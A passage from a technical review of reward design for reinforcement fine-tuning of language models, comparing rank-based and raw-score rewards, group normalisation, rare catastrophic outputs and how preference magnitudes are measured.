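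They illustrate this with a small experiment. DistilGPT2, a small language model, completes the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or parts of words), and a toxicity classifier supplies the reward. Because the outputs are so short, the total probability of all completions containing a word from a list made up mostly of swear words can be calculated exactly, without sampling. PPO and a simpler algorithm, which compares each output's score with the average of the other samples, both reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress.

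Neither algorithm replaced scores with ranks, so keeping magnitudes did not prevent the stall. A penalty of a thousand points has no direct effect on an output that the model never samples during training. (The classifier's scores in this experiment did not contain penalties of that size, so it doesn't test how much one would help on the rare occasions when it applied.)

Zhao and colleagues address the problem by training a second language model to find outputs that score badly but that the main model might still produce. They then train the main model to make those outputs less likely, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. In the toy experiment, the probability of bad completions kept falling and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward.

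They then tested the method on models with 135 million and about one billion parameters, counting an output as bad if its score fell below a fixed threshold. The method gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs than standard training, at least where bad outputs were already rare. The comparison included versions of standard training with a penalty that grows exponentially as the score falls, which gives more weight to how low the worst scores are. In these experiments, finding bad outputs worked better than penalising them more heavily when they happened to occur.

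The two-model method may not work as well on larger models. It did worse than longer standard training when a weaker KL penalty left the main model far from convergence. The second model may also have little to learn from if the main model produces very few bad outputs at the start.

The magnitudes of the scores helped in the search itself. In the main version of the method, the second model looks for outputs in proportion to an exponential of how badly they score, so it keeps moving towards the worst ones. A version that accepted any output scoring below a threshold did worse in limited tests. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this version gives the model no direction when none of the samples falls below the threshold. Methods that optimise the average of the worst few percent of outputs, such as the one in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), can also run short of useful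 samples, because a simple implementation learns about the tail only from the few samples that fall in it.

### Group normalisation has a ceiling too

When a catastrophe does appear in a group, GRPO limits its effect almost as tightly as ranking does. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that no advantage in a group of $G$ outputs can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size, which gives the floor of −2.65 in the example with eight answers.

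The proof needs two facts about normalised scores: they add up to zero, and their squares add up to at most $G$. If one output has advantage $a$, the others must add up to $-a$. Their squares are smallest when they share this total equally, and even then the squares add up to $a^2/(G-1)$. Hence

$$a^2 + \frac{a^2}{G-1} \le G \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |a| \le \sqrt{G-1}$$

In a group of eight, a catastrophic output's advantage can therefore be at most about a third larger in magnitude than the −2 it would get from its rank. An advantage of −1,000 would require a group of about a million outputs.

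The other seven advantages in that example bunch together, and this result is also general. Li and colleagues prove that, as one score goes to minus infinity, the advantage of every other output tends to $1/\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 0.38 in a group of eight. If one answer in eight scores 1,000 points below the others, a one-point lead between two of the remaining seven becomes a difference of about 0.003 in advantage. Ranking does better here because it keeps a fixed step between neighbouring answers, however low the worst score falls.

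Replacing the group's average with a median or another robust estimate doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues show that if the divisor stays moderate, the extreme output's advantage grows without limit, and if the divisor grows enough to contain it, the contrast among ordinary outputs disappears again. They instead compress extreme scores before normalising, which limits the size of the update and preserves the contrast among ordinary outputs but loses information about severity.

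Limiting the influence of extreme scores is sensible if those scores are mistakes, and *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization* treats them as contamination of otherwise clean data. But the formula would treat a real catastrophe the same way. A developer who wants updates to be proportional to severity has to let some of them become very large, as happens when training uses raw scores minus an average. Even then, training code often caps the size of each update at a later stage.

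### What raw magnitudes cost

Large updates are also noisy, and this is the main argument for accepting the cap. Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and costs 10,000 points. The average loss is 1 point per output. The standard deviation is

$$10{,}000 \times \sqrt{p(1-p)} \approx 100$$

About nine in ten batches of 1,024 outputs contain no failures and so give no sign of the risk. In the rest, a failure lowers the batch's average score by nearly 10 points. Estimating the average loss to within 10% (one standard error) would take about a million outputs.

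The noise also makes everything else harder to learn. If ordinary differences in quality have a standard deviation of 1 point, adding these failures raises the variance of the scores about 10,000-fold, so a developer would need about 10,000 times as many samples to detect the same small improvement in ordinary answers. With ranks, these failures add almost nothing to the variance.

Ranking does not make the failure easier to detect, though. If a failure has probability $p$, the standard deviation of the loss it causes is about $1/\sqrt{p}$ times the average loss, or 100 times when $p = 10^{-4}$. This ratio is the same however severe the failure is, and it also holds for the loss in rank. Ranking shrinks both the average and the standard deviation until they are negligible compared with ordinary differences in quality. That helps if the catastrophe is unimportant or if another part of training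 deals with it. Otherwise, the noise is a reason to sample differently, not to drop the failure's severity from the objective.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method for estimating the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. The method alters the model's internal activations to make it less safe, samples from the altered model, and weights each sample by how likely the original model was to produce it. It can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

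The reward model adds a second kind of noise. Choi and colleagues cite its errors in magnitude as one reason to use ranks. These errors are especially harmful when the events that matter are rare. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives an extreme penalty to one harmless output in 1,000. If real catastrophes occur once in 10,000 outputs, ten of every eleven extreme penalties will fall on harmless outputs. Training on raw scores would then mostly teach the model to avoid whatever triggers the false alarms.

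A reward model trained on comparisons is also unlikely to produce a score like the −1,000 in the two-policy example. Once the gap between two scores implies a near-certain preference, widening it barely reduces the training loss. The two reward models in Zhao and colleagues' larger experiments gave scores from around −7 to 7 and from around −10 to 10. On a scale 20 points wide, a one-in-10,000 failure can lower the average score by at most 0.002 points. This is the earlier bound by $p$, with a range of 20 instead of 1. Keeping raw scores from such a model would preserve very little information about catastrophes, because the scores contain little to begin with.

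### Making failures common enough to rank

A developer can also leave the reward as it is and change the prompts. People and automated systems already search for adversarial prompts, written to provoke bad behaviour. If such a prompt raises the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8, about two in three groups of eight outputs contain a failure, compared with 8 in 10,000 before. Training then pushes against far more failures, though no harder against each one. Choosing which harms to search for also brings the developer's judgement of severity back into training.

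This works best when failures are common but still a minority. Suppose a very effective adversarial prompt makes seven of the eight answers in a group dangerous. Under the recipe of Choi and colleagues, the safe answer gets +2 and the dangerous ones get the remaining values, from +1.43 down to −2. Three of the dangerous answers have positive advantages, so training makes them more likely, even though the advantages of all seven add up to −2 and the update discourages dangerous answers on balance.

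Group normalisation does better than ranking here because it keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. If one safe answer scores 2 and seven dangerous ones score between −40 and −38, the safe answer gets about +2.65 and each dangerous one gets about −0.4. If all eight answers are dangerous, neither method helps much, because both reward the answers that score best within the group. Only an absolute standard, such as a fixed score below which every output counts as a failure, would discourage all eight.

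Zhao and colleagues point out that searching for prompts and searching for outputs can work together. Even on an adversarial prompt, some kinds of failure may be rare, and a second model trained to find them can supply more examples. Zhao and colleagues also tested their trained models with an automated attack that adds ten optimised tokens to a prompt. They drew 1,000 answers to each altered prompt and counted the attack as a success if any answer scored below the threshold. Their method appeared to lower the attack's success rate, although the test used only ten prompts.

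Training on adversarial prompts must also make the model less likely to fail on ordinary prompts, where the same failure is rare. The ranking calculations treat each prompt separately, so they cannot predict whether it will, which depends on how the model generalises. A model might learn to recognise the style of an attack and still fail just as often on ordinary prompts.

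## What theory says about learning from very good outputs

Ranks saturate near 1 once a model's outputs score higher than nearly all of its reference samples. Learning then slows, even if the model could still improve a lot.

### Why similar rewards slow training

PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods. At each step they estimate the gradient, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the average reward fastest, and take a small step along it. For a single prompt, the gradient is

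$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \bar r\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the model's own outputs to that prompt. Each output pulls the parameters towards making itself more likely, with a force proportional to how far its reward lies above the average. If all the outputs get the same reward, every bracket is zero and so is the gradient, whether the outputs are excellent or terrible.

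Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turn this into a bound. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards among the model's outputs to a prompt, the gradient for that prompt is at most a constant times $\sigma^{2/3}$. The constant depends on the length of the outputs and on how sensitive the network is to its parameters, but not on how good the outputs are. (The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound proportional to σ itself, which is stricter when σ is small.)

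Most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients. This doesn't solve the problem, because Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with a small spread of rewards still contribute little to it compared with the others. Razin, Zhou and colleagues looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of them, many prompts had outputs that all scored about equally badly. On two of those three, the initial spread of a prompt's rewards correlated with how much PPO changed its average reward, at 0.48 and 0.46. For supervised training on example answers, which uses no rewards, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.16. These were small, older models with uniformly poor outputs, but the formula applies equally to uniformly good outputs.

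*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from a single step to all of training. It proves that raising the average reward by a given amount takes a minimum time, which scales with the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum tenfold. A reward model can order every pair of outputs correctly and still make training slow if its rewards vary too little.

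They tested this by treating one reward model's scores as the truth and making a second version that kept the order of all outputs but compressed the gaps between them. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with a policy-gradient method that does not divide by the standard deviation. The true reward rose considerably more slowly with the compressed version than with less accurate reward models that spread the outputs further apart. Across the reward models they tried, the initial variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the training reward after one pass through the data, and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward.

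This result favours ranks at the start of training. Compressing the gaps between scores could not have slowed a model that learned from ranks. When scores are finely graded, the ranks of the initial model's outputs have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.289, on every prompt, so no prompt drops out of training merely because its raw scores are close together. But Razin, Wang and colleagues also prove that a reward that separates one model's outputs well may barely separate another's. The model changes during training while its reference outputs stay the same, so ranks that separate its outputs well at the start may not do so later.

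### How quickly the spread of ranks disappears

Suppose training has brought the model to the level of best-of-$N$ sampling from the reference policy. The ranks of its outputs then have density $N u^{N-1}$, and their standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{(N+1)^2 (N+2)}}$$

which is close to $1/N$ when $N$ is large. The table compares this with raw scores that follow a normal distribution under the reference policy.

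| Model equivalent to best-of-$N$ | Standard deviation of exact ranks | Standard deviation of raw scores | Outputs that tie at the top, with 20 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.289 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.59 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.43 | 83% |

As $N$ increases from 1 to 100, the spread of the ranks shrinks by a factor of 29, while the spread of the raw scores shrinks by a factor of 2.3. An output that beats 99% of reference outputs can gain at most 0.01 in rank, but its raw score can still rise substantially.

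The last column follows from the same symmetry as the win rate of best-of-$N$. An output ties at the top if it scores at least as well as all $n$ references. The best of the $N$ draws behind the output and the $n$ references is equally likely to be any of the $N+n$, so the output comes top with probability $N/(N+n)$. All eight outputs in a group tie at the top about 2% of the time at $N=10$ and about 60% of the time at $N=100$, and those groups add nothing to the gradient of the reward.

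In practice, the spread of ranks shrinks first on the prompts where the model has improved most. This can be useful because it shifts training toward prompts where the model's answers are still ordinary, but it also ends the search for excellent answers on the prompts where the spread has shrunk. If the spread shrank at the same pace on every prompt, Adam or a higher learning rate could compensate, because the noise from sampling outputs shrinks along with the gradient. The KL penalty and the error in estimating ranks from a few references do not shrink with the spread.

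The KL penalty also determines how severe the flattening is. Under the optimal policy for the plain rank, the standard deviation of the ranks is approximately β, so at β = 0.1 it falls to about 0.1, a third of its initial value. The extreme flattening in the last row of the table occurs only when β is around 0.01 or lower, or when there is no penalty. Matrenok and colleagues used penalties this weak, with β as low as 0.003, when they tested their quantile-reward method, and most of their best models came from weak penalties.

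Their method is also less exposed to this slowdown, because it does not follow the policy gradient. The size of each update depends on how far an output's probability is from its target. Two outputs that tie at the top have the same target, so the method still cannot distinguish between them.

### The cap on rare, excellent outputs

At β = 0.1, an output's probability can rise at most tenfold, so a very good output that appeared once in 10,000 attempts would appear at most about once in 1,000. To make the best 0.01% of outputs appear half the time after one round of training, a developer would have to lower β to about 0.00014.

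For the same overall change in the model, raw scores can increase the probability of very good outputs more than ranks can. If the reference model's scores are normally distributed and both methods are limited to a KL divergence of 1.30 from that model, the optimal model for raw scores produces outputs from the reference model's top 0.01% about 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for ranks. Whether this is an advantage depends on how accurate the top scores are.

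### Refreshing the references

Matrenok and colleagues propose drawing new references from the improved model, which deals with both problems. The ranks of the model's outputs are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the tenfold cap applies to each round separately. With β = 0.1 and full convergence in every round, the share of outputs from the original best 0.01% would rise from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1%, 9%, 61% and 99.8% over five rounds. Many developers already train in rounds. Matrenok and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 models, whose developers updated the reference model and sampled from it again at each round.

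The main drawback of refreshing the references is that the model moves further from its starting point. Its KL divergence from there would be at least 9 after those five rounds, compared with 1.30 after the first. Refreshing also takes computation, since 20 references for each of 10,000 prompts means generating and scoring 200,000 outputs per round. Finally, a rank of 0.9 is harder to reach after each refresh, so the average reward falls back to about one half and no longer shows progress across rounds.

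A developer can instead refresh only the samples used for ranking and leave the KL penalty tied to the original model. This still limits total movement, but more loosely. If the new samples come from a model equal to best-of-10, the most an output's probability can grow at β = 0.1 rises from a factor of 10 to about 90. The formula for $Z$ also no longer holds, because it assumes that the ranks and the penalty use the same reference policy.

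### Reshaping the top of the scale

A developer can get the effect of better references without generating them. An output with rank $F$ against the original references beats a best-of-10 answer if it beats all ten draws from which that answer was chosen, which happens with probability $F^{10}$. Raising ranks to the tenth power is therefore equivalent to ranking against best-of-10 answers. For a model at the level of best-of-100, this increases the standard deviation of the reward from 0.0098 to 0.083.

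The extra resolution at the top leaves less resolution on the rest of the scale. A median output gets a reward of about 0.001, so training barely distinguishes it from the worst output the reference policy can produce. Reshaping also can't separate outputs that already tie. Any output that beats all 20 references has an estimated rank of 1, and 1 to the tenth power is still 1.

In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) derive a less drastic reshaping, but their aim is to counter sharpening. This is their term for training that concentrates probability on solutions a model already finds easily, which raises its success rate on a single attempt but can reduce the range of problems it solves in many attempts. They maximise the expected rank of the best of $k$ outputs, minus the KL penalty, and show that training on single outputs with a transformed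 rank has the same optimal policy. The transformation is a convex curve with a slope of $k$ at the top, and with $k=1$ it is the plain rank plus a constant.

Solving their equations for $k=4$ and β = 0.1 shows that this curve makes the best outputs about 10.5 times as likely, hardly more than the plain rank does. The worst outputs keep about half of their original probability, whereas the plain rank makes them 2,200 times less likely. This makes sense if someone will run four attempts and keep the best, as with code that can be tested. It is a poor choice for a model whose users see every answer, because an objective that counts only the best of four does little to make harmful answers less likely.

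### Errors in high ranks

Reshaping also magnifies mistakes in the estimated ranks. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues calculated the effect exactly for a set of 30 references and β = 0.1. They define noise as the standard deviation of the transformed reward across possible reference sets, and bias as the difference between its average and its true value. For $k=4$, the noise at a true rank of 0.5 is 2.6% of the reward's range and the bias is 0.7%. At a true rank of 0.9, they are 18.3% and 4.4%. The bias is upwards because the curve steepens towards the top, so overestimating a rank adds more reward than underestimating it by the same amount removes.

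The plain rank has no bias, and its noise is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$ for a true rank $q$ and $n$ references. With 30 references, that is 9.1% of the range at a rank of 0.5 and 5.5% at 0.9. Ranks near the top thus have smaller errors in absolute terms. But the real differences up there are smaller still. For a model at the level of best-of-$N$, dividing the average variance of the errors by the variance of the true ranks gives

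$$\frac{N+1}{n}$$

With 30 references, the errors in the estimated ranks have the same variance as the true ranks at about best-of-29, and 3.4 times the variance at best-of-100. Part of this error moves all the ranks on a prompt up or down together, which does no harm because training subtracts an average. The rest creates ties and makes the gaps between ranks too large or too small. It can't reverse the order of two outputs, because both are compared with the same references.

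With 30 references, an output with a true rank of 0.99 has a 74% chance of beating them all and getting the top rank. With 300 references, the chance falls to about 5%. For a model at best-of-$N$, limiting ties at the top to a tenth of outputs takes $9N$ references, or 900 when $N$ is 100. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues point out that a set of references drawn once, before training, causes the same distortion at every update, so longer training doesn't average it out.

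Reward errors on top-ranked outputs matter more than errors elsewhere because the optimal policy produces mostly top-ranked outputs. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a reward whose values are evenly distributed from 0 to 1 under the reference policy, as ranks are. The optimal policy's win rate is an average that weights an output at rank $u$ in proportion to $e^{u/\beta}$. At β = 0.1, an output at rank 1 has about 150 times the weight of one at rank 0.5.

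They illustrate the theorem with a reward model that orders the best outputs exactly backwards and all others correctly. If the reversed part is the top tenth, their formula gives a true win rate of 89% instead of 90% at β = 0.1, and 91% instead of 99% at β = 0.01. The loss is small while the model stays near its references and grows as it moves away from them. In the opposite case, where only the top tenth is ordered correctly, they find that the win rate still comes close to the optimum once the model has moved a moderate distance.

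### Ranking within the group

When outputs are ranked against each other, they can never all be better than the outputs they are compared with. With eight outputs, the advantages in Choi and colleagues' method have a standard deviation of 1.31 whether the scores differ by points or by thousandths of a point, even if the small differences are only noise.

This constant spread makes the updates noisier as well as larger. Choi and colleagues prove that the expected squared noise in the gradient is larger than GRPO's by a factor of

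$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

which is 1.71 for a group of eight, and they expect the model to move away from its starting point faster as a result. The factor comes from their choice of ±2 for the best and worst outputs. With ±1.53, it would be exactly 1 for a group of eight. Some of the faster training that they report in comparison with GRPO may therefore be the effect of larger steps, which a developer could also get by raising GRPO's learning rate.

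### When dividing by the standard deviation restores the signal

GRPO's group normalisation also keeps the advantages at a constant size, and a developer can apply it to rank rewards as well as raw scores. If the ranks in a group have a standard deviation of 0.0098, dividing by it gives them a standard deviation of 1. This undoes the flattening, as long as the small differences are real.

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge and Liang (2026) give a theoretical case for dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards. A safe step size depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. They connect a prompt's curvature to the variance of its rewards, so prompts whose outputs get similar rewards, which have small gradients, also tolerate larger steps. Dividing by the standard deviation supplies those larger steps, and they prove that under mild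 conditions it improves the guaranteed speed of convergence. The benefit depends on prompts differing from one another, and in their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model the normalisation schemes were statistically indistinguishable.

The main argument against normalising scores is that it amplifies noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes each score as a true value plus an error. Normalisation rescales the scores to a fixed spread, so the errors account for more of that spread as the true values converge. Suppose the true scores of reference outputs have a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The errors then make up 20% of the variance at the start of training and 58% once the model's outputs are as good as the best of 100 reference outputs. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training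 language models as agents, proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in a normalised gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that removing the division while training on a Bradley–Terry reward model improved both the quality and the variety of the outputs. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and error-free. Division is therefore harmful mainly with learned scores, the kind developers usually rank.

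The division can also change the goal of training. *GradAlign* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, notes that in a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the scores. GRPO with groups of two is therefore a ranking method, and on average it raises the probability of beating an output of the current model. Take three equally likely outputs with scores of 0, 1 and 10. Training on raw scores discourages the middle output, because its score is well below the average of 3.7. Training on normalised pairs neither encourages nor discourages it overall, because it wins as often as it loses.

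With scores that only mark an answer right or wrong, the direction of the gradient for each prompt stays the same and only its weight changes. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that for large groups the division replaces a prompt's success rate $t$ by

$$\frac{2}{\pi} \arcsin \sqrt{t}$$

This curve is steep at both ends. A prompt the model solves 99% of the time gets about five times as much weight, relative to plain success rate, as one it solves half the time.

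### When every output ties

If all the rewards in a group are identical, no division can help, because the numerator is also zero. At a success rate of 99%, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. The rewards are also identical when all eight outputs beat every reference, even if their raw scores are far apart. A developer who still has the raw scores can break those ties by ranking the outputs within the group. If the raw scores are equal too, the developer needs another source of information to distinguish the outputs.

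In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training two small models on mathematics problems for which all eight answers sampled from the initial model had been correct. One method, zero-padding, adds two or three imaginary failures when calculating the group's average and standard deviation, which gives every correct answer the same positive advantage. Compared with ordinary GRPO, zero-padding raised the smaller model's average score on eight benchmarks from 28.9 to 29.2 or 30.7, depending on the number of failures added. It lowered the larger model's average from 38.7 to 32.9 or 35.9.

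The gradient formula suggests why. A constant advantage has no effect on average, because a model can't make all its outputs more likely at once. But in any one batch, a constant advantage favours whichever answers the model sampled.

Asking the model to write deliberately wrong solutions and putting two in each group of eight worked better, raising the average scores to 31.5 and 41.2. Unlike the imaginary failures, the wrong solutions gave the model specific examples to move away from during training.

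Ties can also come from a coarse scoring scheme. Zhang, Wang and colleagues score answers with rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that another model checks one by one. They note that excellent and great answers can easily meet the same criteria, so they had a language model compare pairs of strong answers and turn the differences into new criteria. On one set of general prompts, training with the original rubrics gave a win rate of 31.3% against a stronger model. Refining the rubrics on four varied pairs of great answers raised this to 39.7%, while refining them on a single pair of weaker answers gave 33.5%. Some of the gain may come from better criteria in general, but the smaller gain from the weaker pair suggests that finer distinctions among the best answers also contributed.

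## Measurements of whether reward magnitudes carry information

Ranking discards the gaps between reward scores. This loses little if the gaps are mostly noise, as Choi and colleagues suggest in arguing for ranks, but more if a wide gap reliably means that people consider the lower-scored output much worse.

### What comparisons reveal

Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap between two scores gives

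$$r_i - r_j = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of people who choose output $i$ over output $j$. The gap depends only on how often people agree. How much they care does not appear in the formula.

Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers that differ only in one obvious spelling mistake, and 999 choose the correct spelling. Another 1,000 compare a safe dose of a medicine with a lethal one, and 999 choose the safe dose. The first group's preference is mild and the second's is strong, but the best-fitting gap between Bradley–Terry scores is $\ln 999$, or about 6.9 points, for both pairs. If everyone had agreed, the gap would be infinite for both. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses a similar pair of examples to argue against reading Bradley–Terry scores as measures of importance.

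A gap between reward scores can measure how strongly people prefer one output only if they choose more consistently when they care more. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, assume something close to this: annotators are more likely to pick the better output when the difference in true quality is larger. This is plausible for two summaries of similar quality, but it can fail when an error's importance doesn't match how easy it is to notice. Annotators might catch a trivial spelling mistake and miss a wrong dose that could be fatal.

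Developers also rarely measure $p$ itself, because most preference datasets contain only one comparison of each pair. Sun and colleagues count 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare language models. That is more than 26,000 comparisons per model, whereas a typical reward-model dataset has half as many comparisons as outputs. The reward model therefore has to infer the size of each gap from other, similar pairs.

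The widest reward gaps are the hardest to estimate. Sun and colleagues derive a bound on the estimation error that includes the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the rate of agreement, and this factor grows rapidly as agreement approaches 100%. Overestimating $p$ by 0.09 percentage points changes the estimated gap by 0.004 when the true value is 50%, but by 2.3 when it is 99.9%. They conclude that annotators should compare outputs of fairly similar quality. A dataset built on that advice would contain few comparisons between a good answer and a catastrophic one.

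### The case that order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need accurate gaps between reward scores, because a reward model is for finding good outputs and any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best output. They therefore propose order consistency as the goal, which means the reward model ranks any two outputs in the same order as the true reward. An ordinary classifier that predicts whether an output won its comparison can meet this goal without the Bradley–Terry formula.

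They also prove that a reward model can recover the true order by matching noisy annotations. If the model agrees with 99.95% of the annotators' choices, and the annotators are right at least 99.5% of the time on all but a share κ of pairs, then the model orders at least 91% minus κ of pairs correctly. Few annotators of open-ended answers are likely to be that reliable, so the result shows that the approach can work but probably doesn't guarantee that it will on real data.

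The argument holds when a system picks the best of several answers. It is weaker for training under a KL penalty, where raw scores and ranks can lead to different policies even though they put answers in the same order. Order consistency also covers answers to different prompts, whereas ranking keeps only the order within a prompt. Because the guarantee is an average over pairs, a reward model could meet it and still misplace all the rare outputs that cause serious harm.

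### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparing answers to the same prompt cannot always identify the best model. For example, one model may be better on a medical question and another on a question of style. Two developers may agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the medical question and the other about the style question. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that learns only from comparisons must return the same model to both, and it will be the wrong model for one of them.

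The theorem assumes that each developer has consistent preferences over whole models, and that among the available models, doing well on one prompt can mean doing worse on another. If training could produce the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs in a run of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the validation prompts they tracked ended with a higher loss than at the start.

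Applying this theorem only to ranking can be misleading, because it applies equally to raw scores from a reward model trained on comparisons. The magnitudes of those scores come from the same data. Noisy choices can provide extra information about importance only with an added assumption, such as Bradley–Terry, that links importance to how consistent the choices are. A developer who keeps the raw scores relies on that assumption to settle the trade-off between medicine and style.

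### People who disagree

Even on a single prompt, comparisons can hide how much an answer matters to a minority. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a population in which each user values every answer between 0 and 1. A user chooses answer $x$ over answer $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-b\,(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

where $u$ is the user's own valuation and $b$ sets how reliably users choose what they value more.

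Suppose $b = 5$. One user in ten values $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 0, while the other nine value $x$ at 0 and $y$ at 0.05. The average value is 0.1 for $x$ and 0.045 for $y$, yet $y$ wins 50.7% of comparisons. The minority's preference is twenty times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choices only about eight times as far from an even split, because a choice probability cannot exceed 1.

Gölz and colleagues call the resulting loss distortion: the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a training method achieves, for the population where the method does worst. If each user contributes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

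$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

which is about 2.5 when $b = 5$. So for any method that learns from such data, there is a population for which it achieves at most about 40% of the possible value. Collecting several comparisons from each user does not lower this bound for standard RLHF.

Their results on particular methods favour win rates over fitted scores. Standard RLHF fits one Bradley–Terry reward model to everyone's choices, and its distortion can grow exponentially with $b$ under a KL limit. Nash Learning from Human Feedback looks for the policy with the best win rate against its strongest opponent, and its distortion stays near $b/2$, about the lowest possible. Ranking by a single reward model lacks this advantage. In the example, such a model would score $y$ slightly above $x$, and the rank reward would count every comparison between them as a full win for $y$.

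The theorem is of little use for catastrophes because the values of any two answers can differ by at most one point. For a catastrophe to be a million times worse than an ordinary flaw, the flaw must lower an answer's value by at most a millionth of a point. With $b = 5$, users would then choose between a flawed answer and a flawless one almost at random.

### Asking people what an improvement is worth

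If comparisons don't capture how much better one answer is than another, developers can ask annotators directly. Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The annotators reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing an answer.

With enough of these judgements to cover every prompt and pair of answers, fitting a reward to the dollar amounts and maximising the average reward always selects the best available model. The proof assumes that annotators report their true values and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to them.

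The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO trained on reward magnitudes favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, about one in eight, and the magnitude version favoured the preferred model in 92% of those.

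In a simulation that treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth, training on the exact gaps between scores led to an average reward 50% higher than training only on the direction of each preference, which indicates how much error-free magnitudes could help. Most of the advantage came from pairs with wide gaps. The gains were smaller with human judgements. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on magnitudes preferred the better of two held-out answers 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the same model trained with ordinary DPO, which uses only the direction. When each pair was weighted by the stated size of the preference, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Ordinary DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style.

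These amounts measure ordinary differences in quality. One randomly chosen high value, 6.34, was for replacing a spreadsheet error message with an answer about data structures. A low one, 0.13, was for a more formal explanation of the nuclear family. If one output in 10,000 were catastrophic, 25,000 pairs would contain about five, too few to learn how much worse they are. The distribution of the amounts also had thinner tails than Bradley–Terry implies, so extreme values were scarce.

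### Graded labels

A cheaper option is to let annotators choose between labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Developers already collect such labels but don't always use them. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 models chose from four levels of preference. In training, Meta treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the others.

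A label's meaning depends on the instructions given to annotators. Liu and colleagues suggest telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. The paper assumes the labels are right on average, and proves that finer labels then reduce the noise in training without changing what the reward model learns with unlimited data. The spelling mistake and the lethal dose would still get the same label under these instructions, since nearly everyone would agree on which answer was better in both cases.

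In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead treat each label as a range of score gaps. Their reward model learns the boundaries between the ranges along with the scores, so two responses should score further apart if the label is "significantly better" than if it is "slightly better". They trained it on HelpSteer2, a dataset with seven labels from −3 to +3, and compared it with a Bradley–Terry model that used only the direction of each preference. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model.

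The test was RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. An error is a pair in which the worse answer gets the higher score, and its margin is the difference between the two scores. The last row of the table gives the ratio of the largest margin to the mean.

| Errors on RewardBench | Plain Bradley–Terry | Graded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 433 | 282 |
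| Mean margin | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Largest margin | about 20 | about 2.5 |
| Largest margin divided by mean | about 5.2 | about 5.0 |

The 87% fall in the mean margin depends on the scale of the scores, unlike the 35% fall in the number of errors. Afsharrad and colleagues calculated margins from raw scores, so dividing every score of the plain model by 7.6 would give it the same mean margin as the graded model without changing any rankings. The two models' scores are likely to differ in scale because the graded model's training includes a penalty on large boundaries, which also keeps its scores small. In runs on a related dataset, the graded model's average scores for better and worse answers on evaluation data stayed between about −2 and 2 with the penalty, but kept growing without it.

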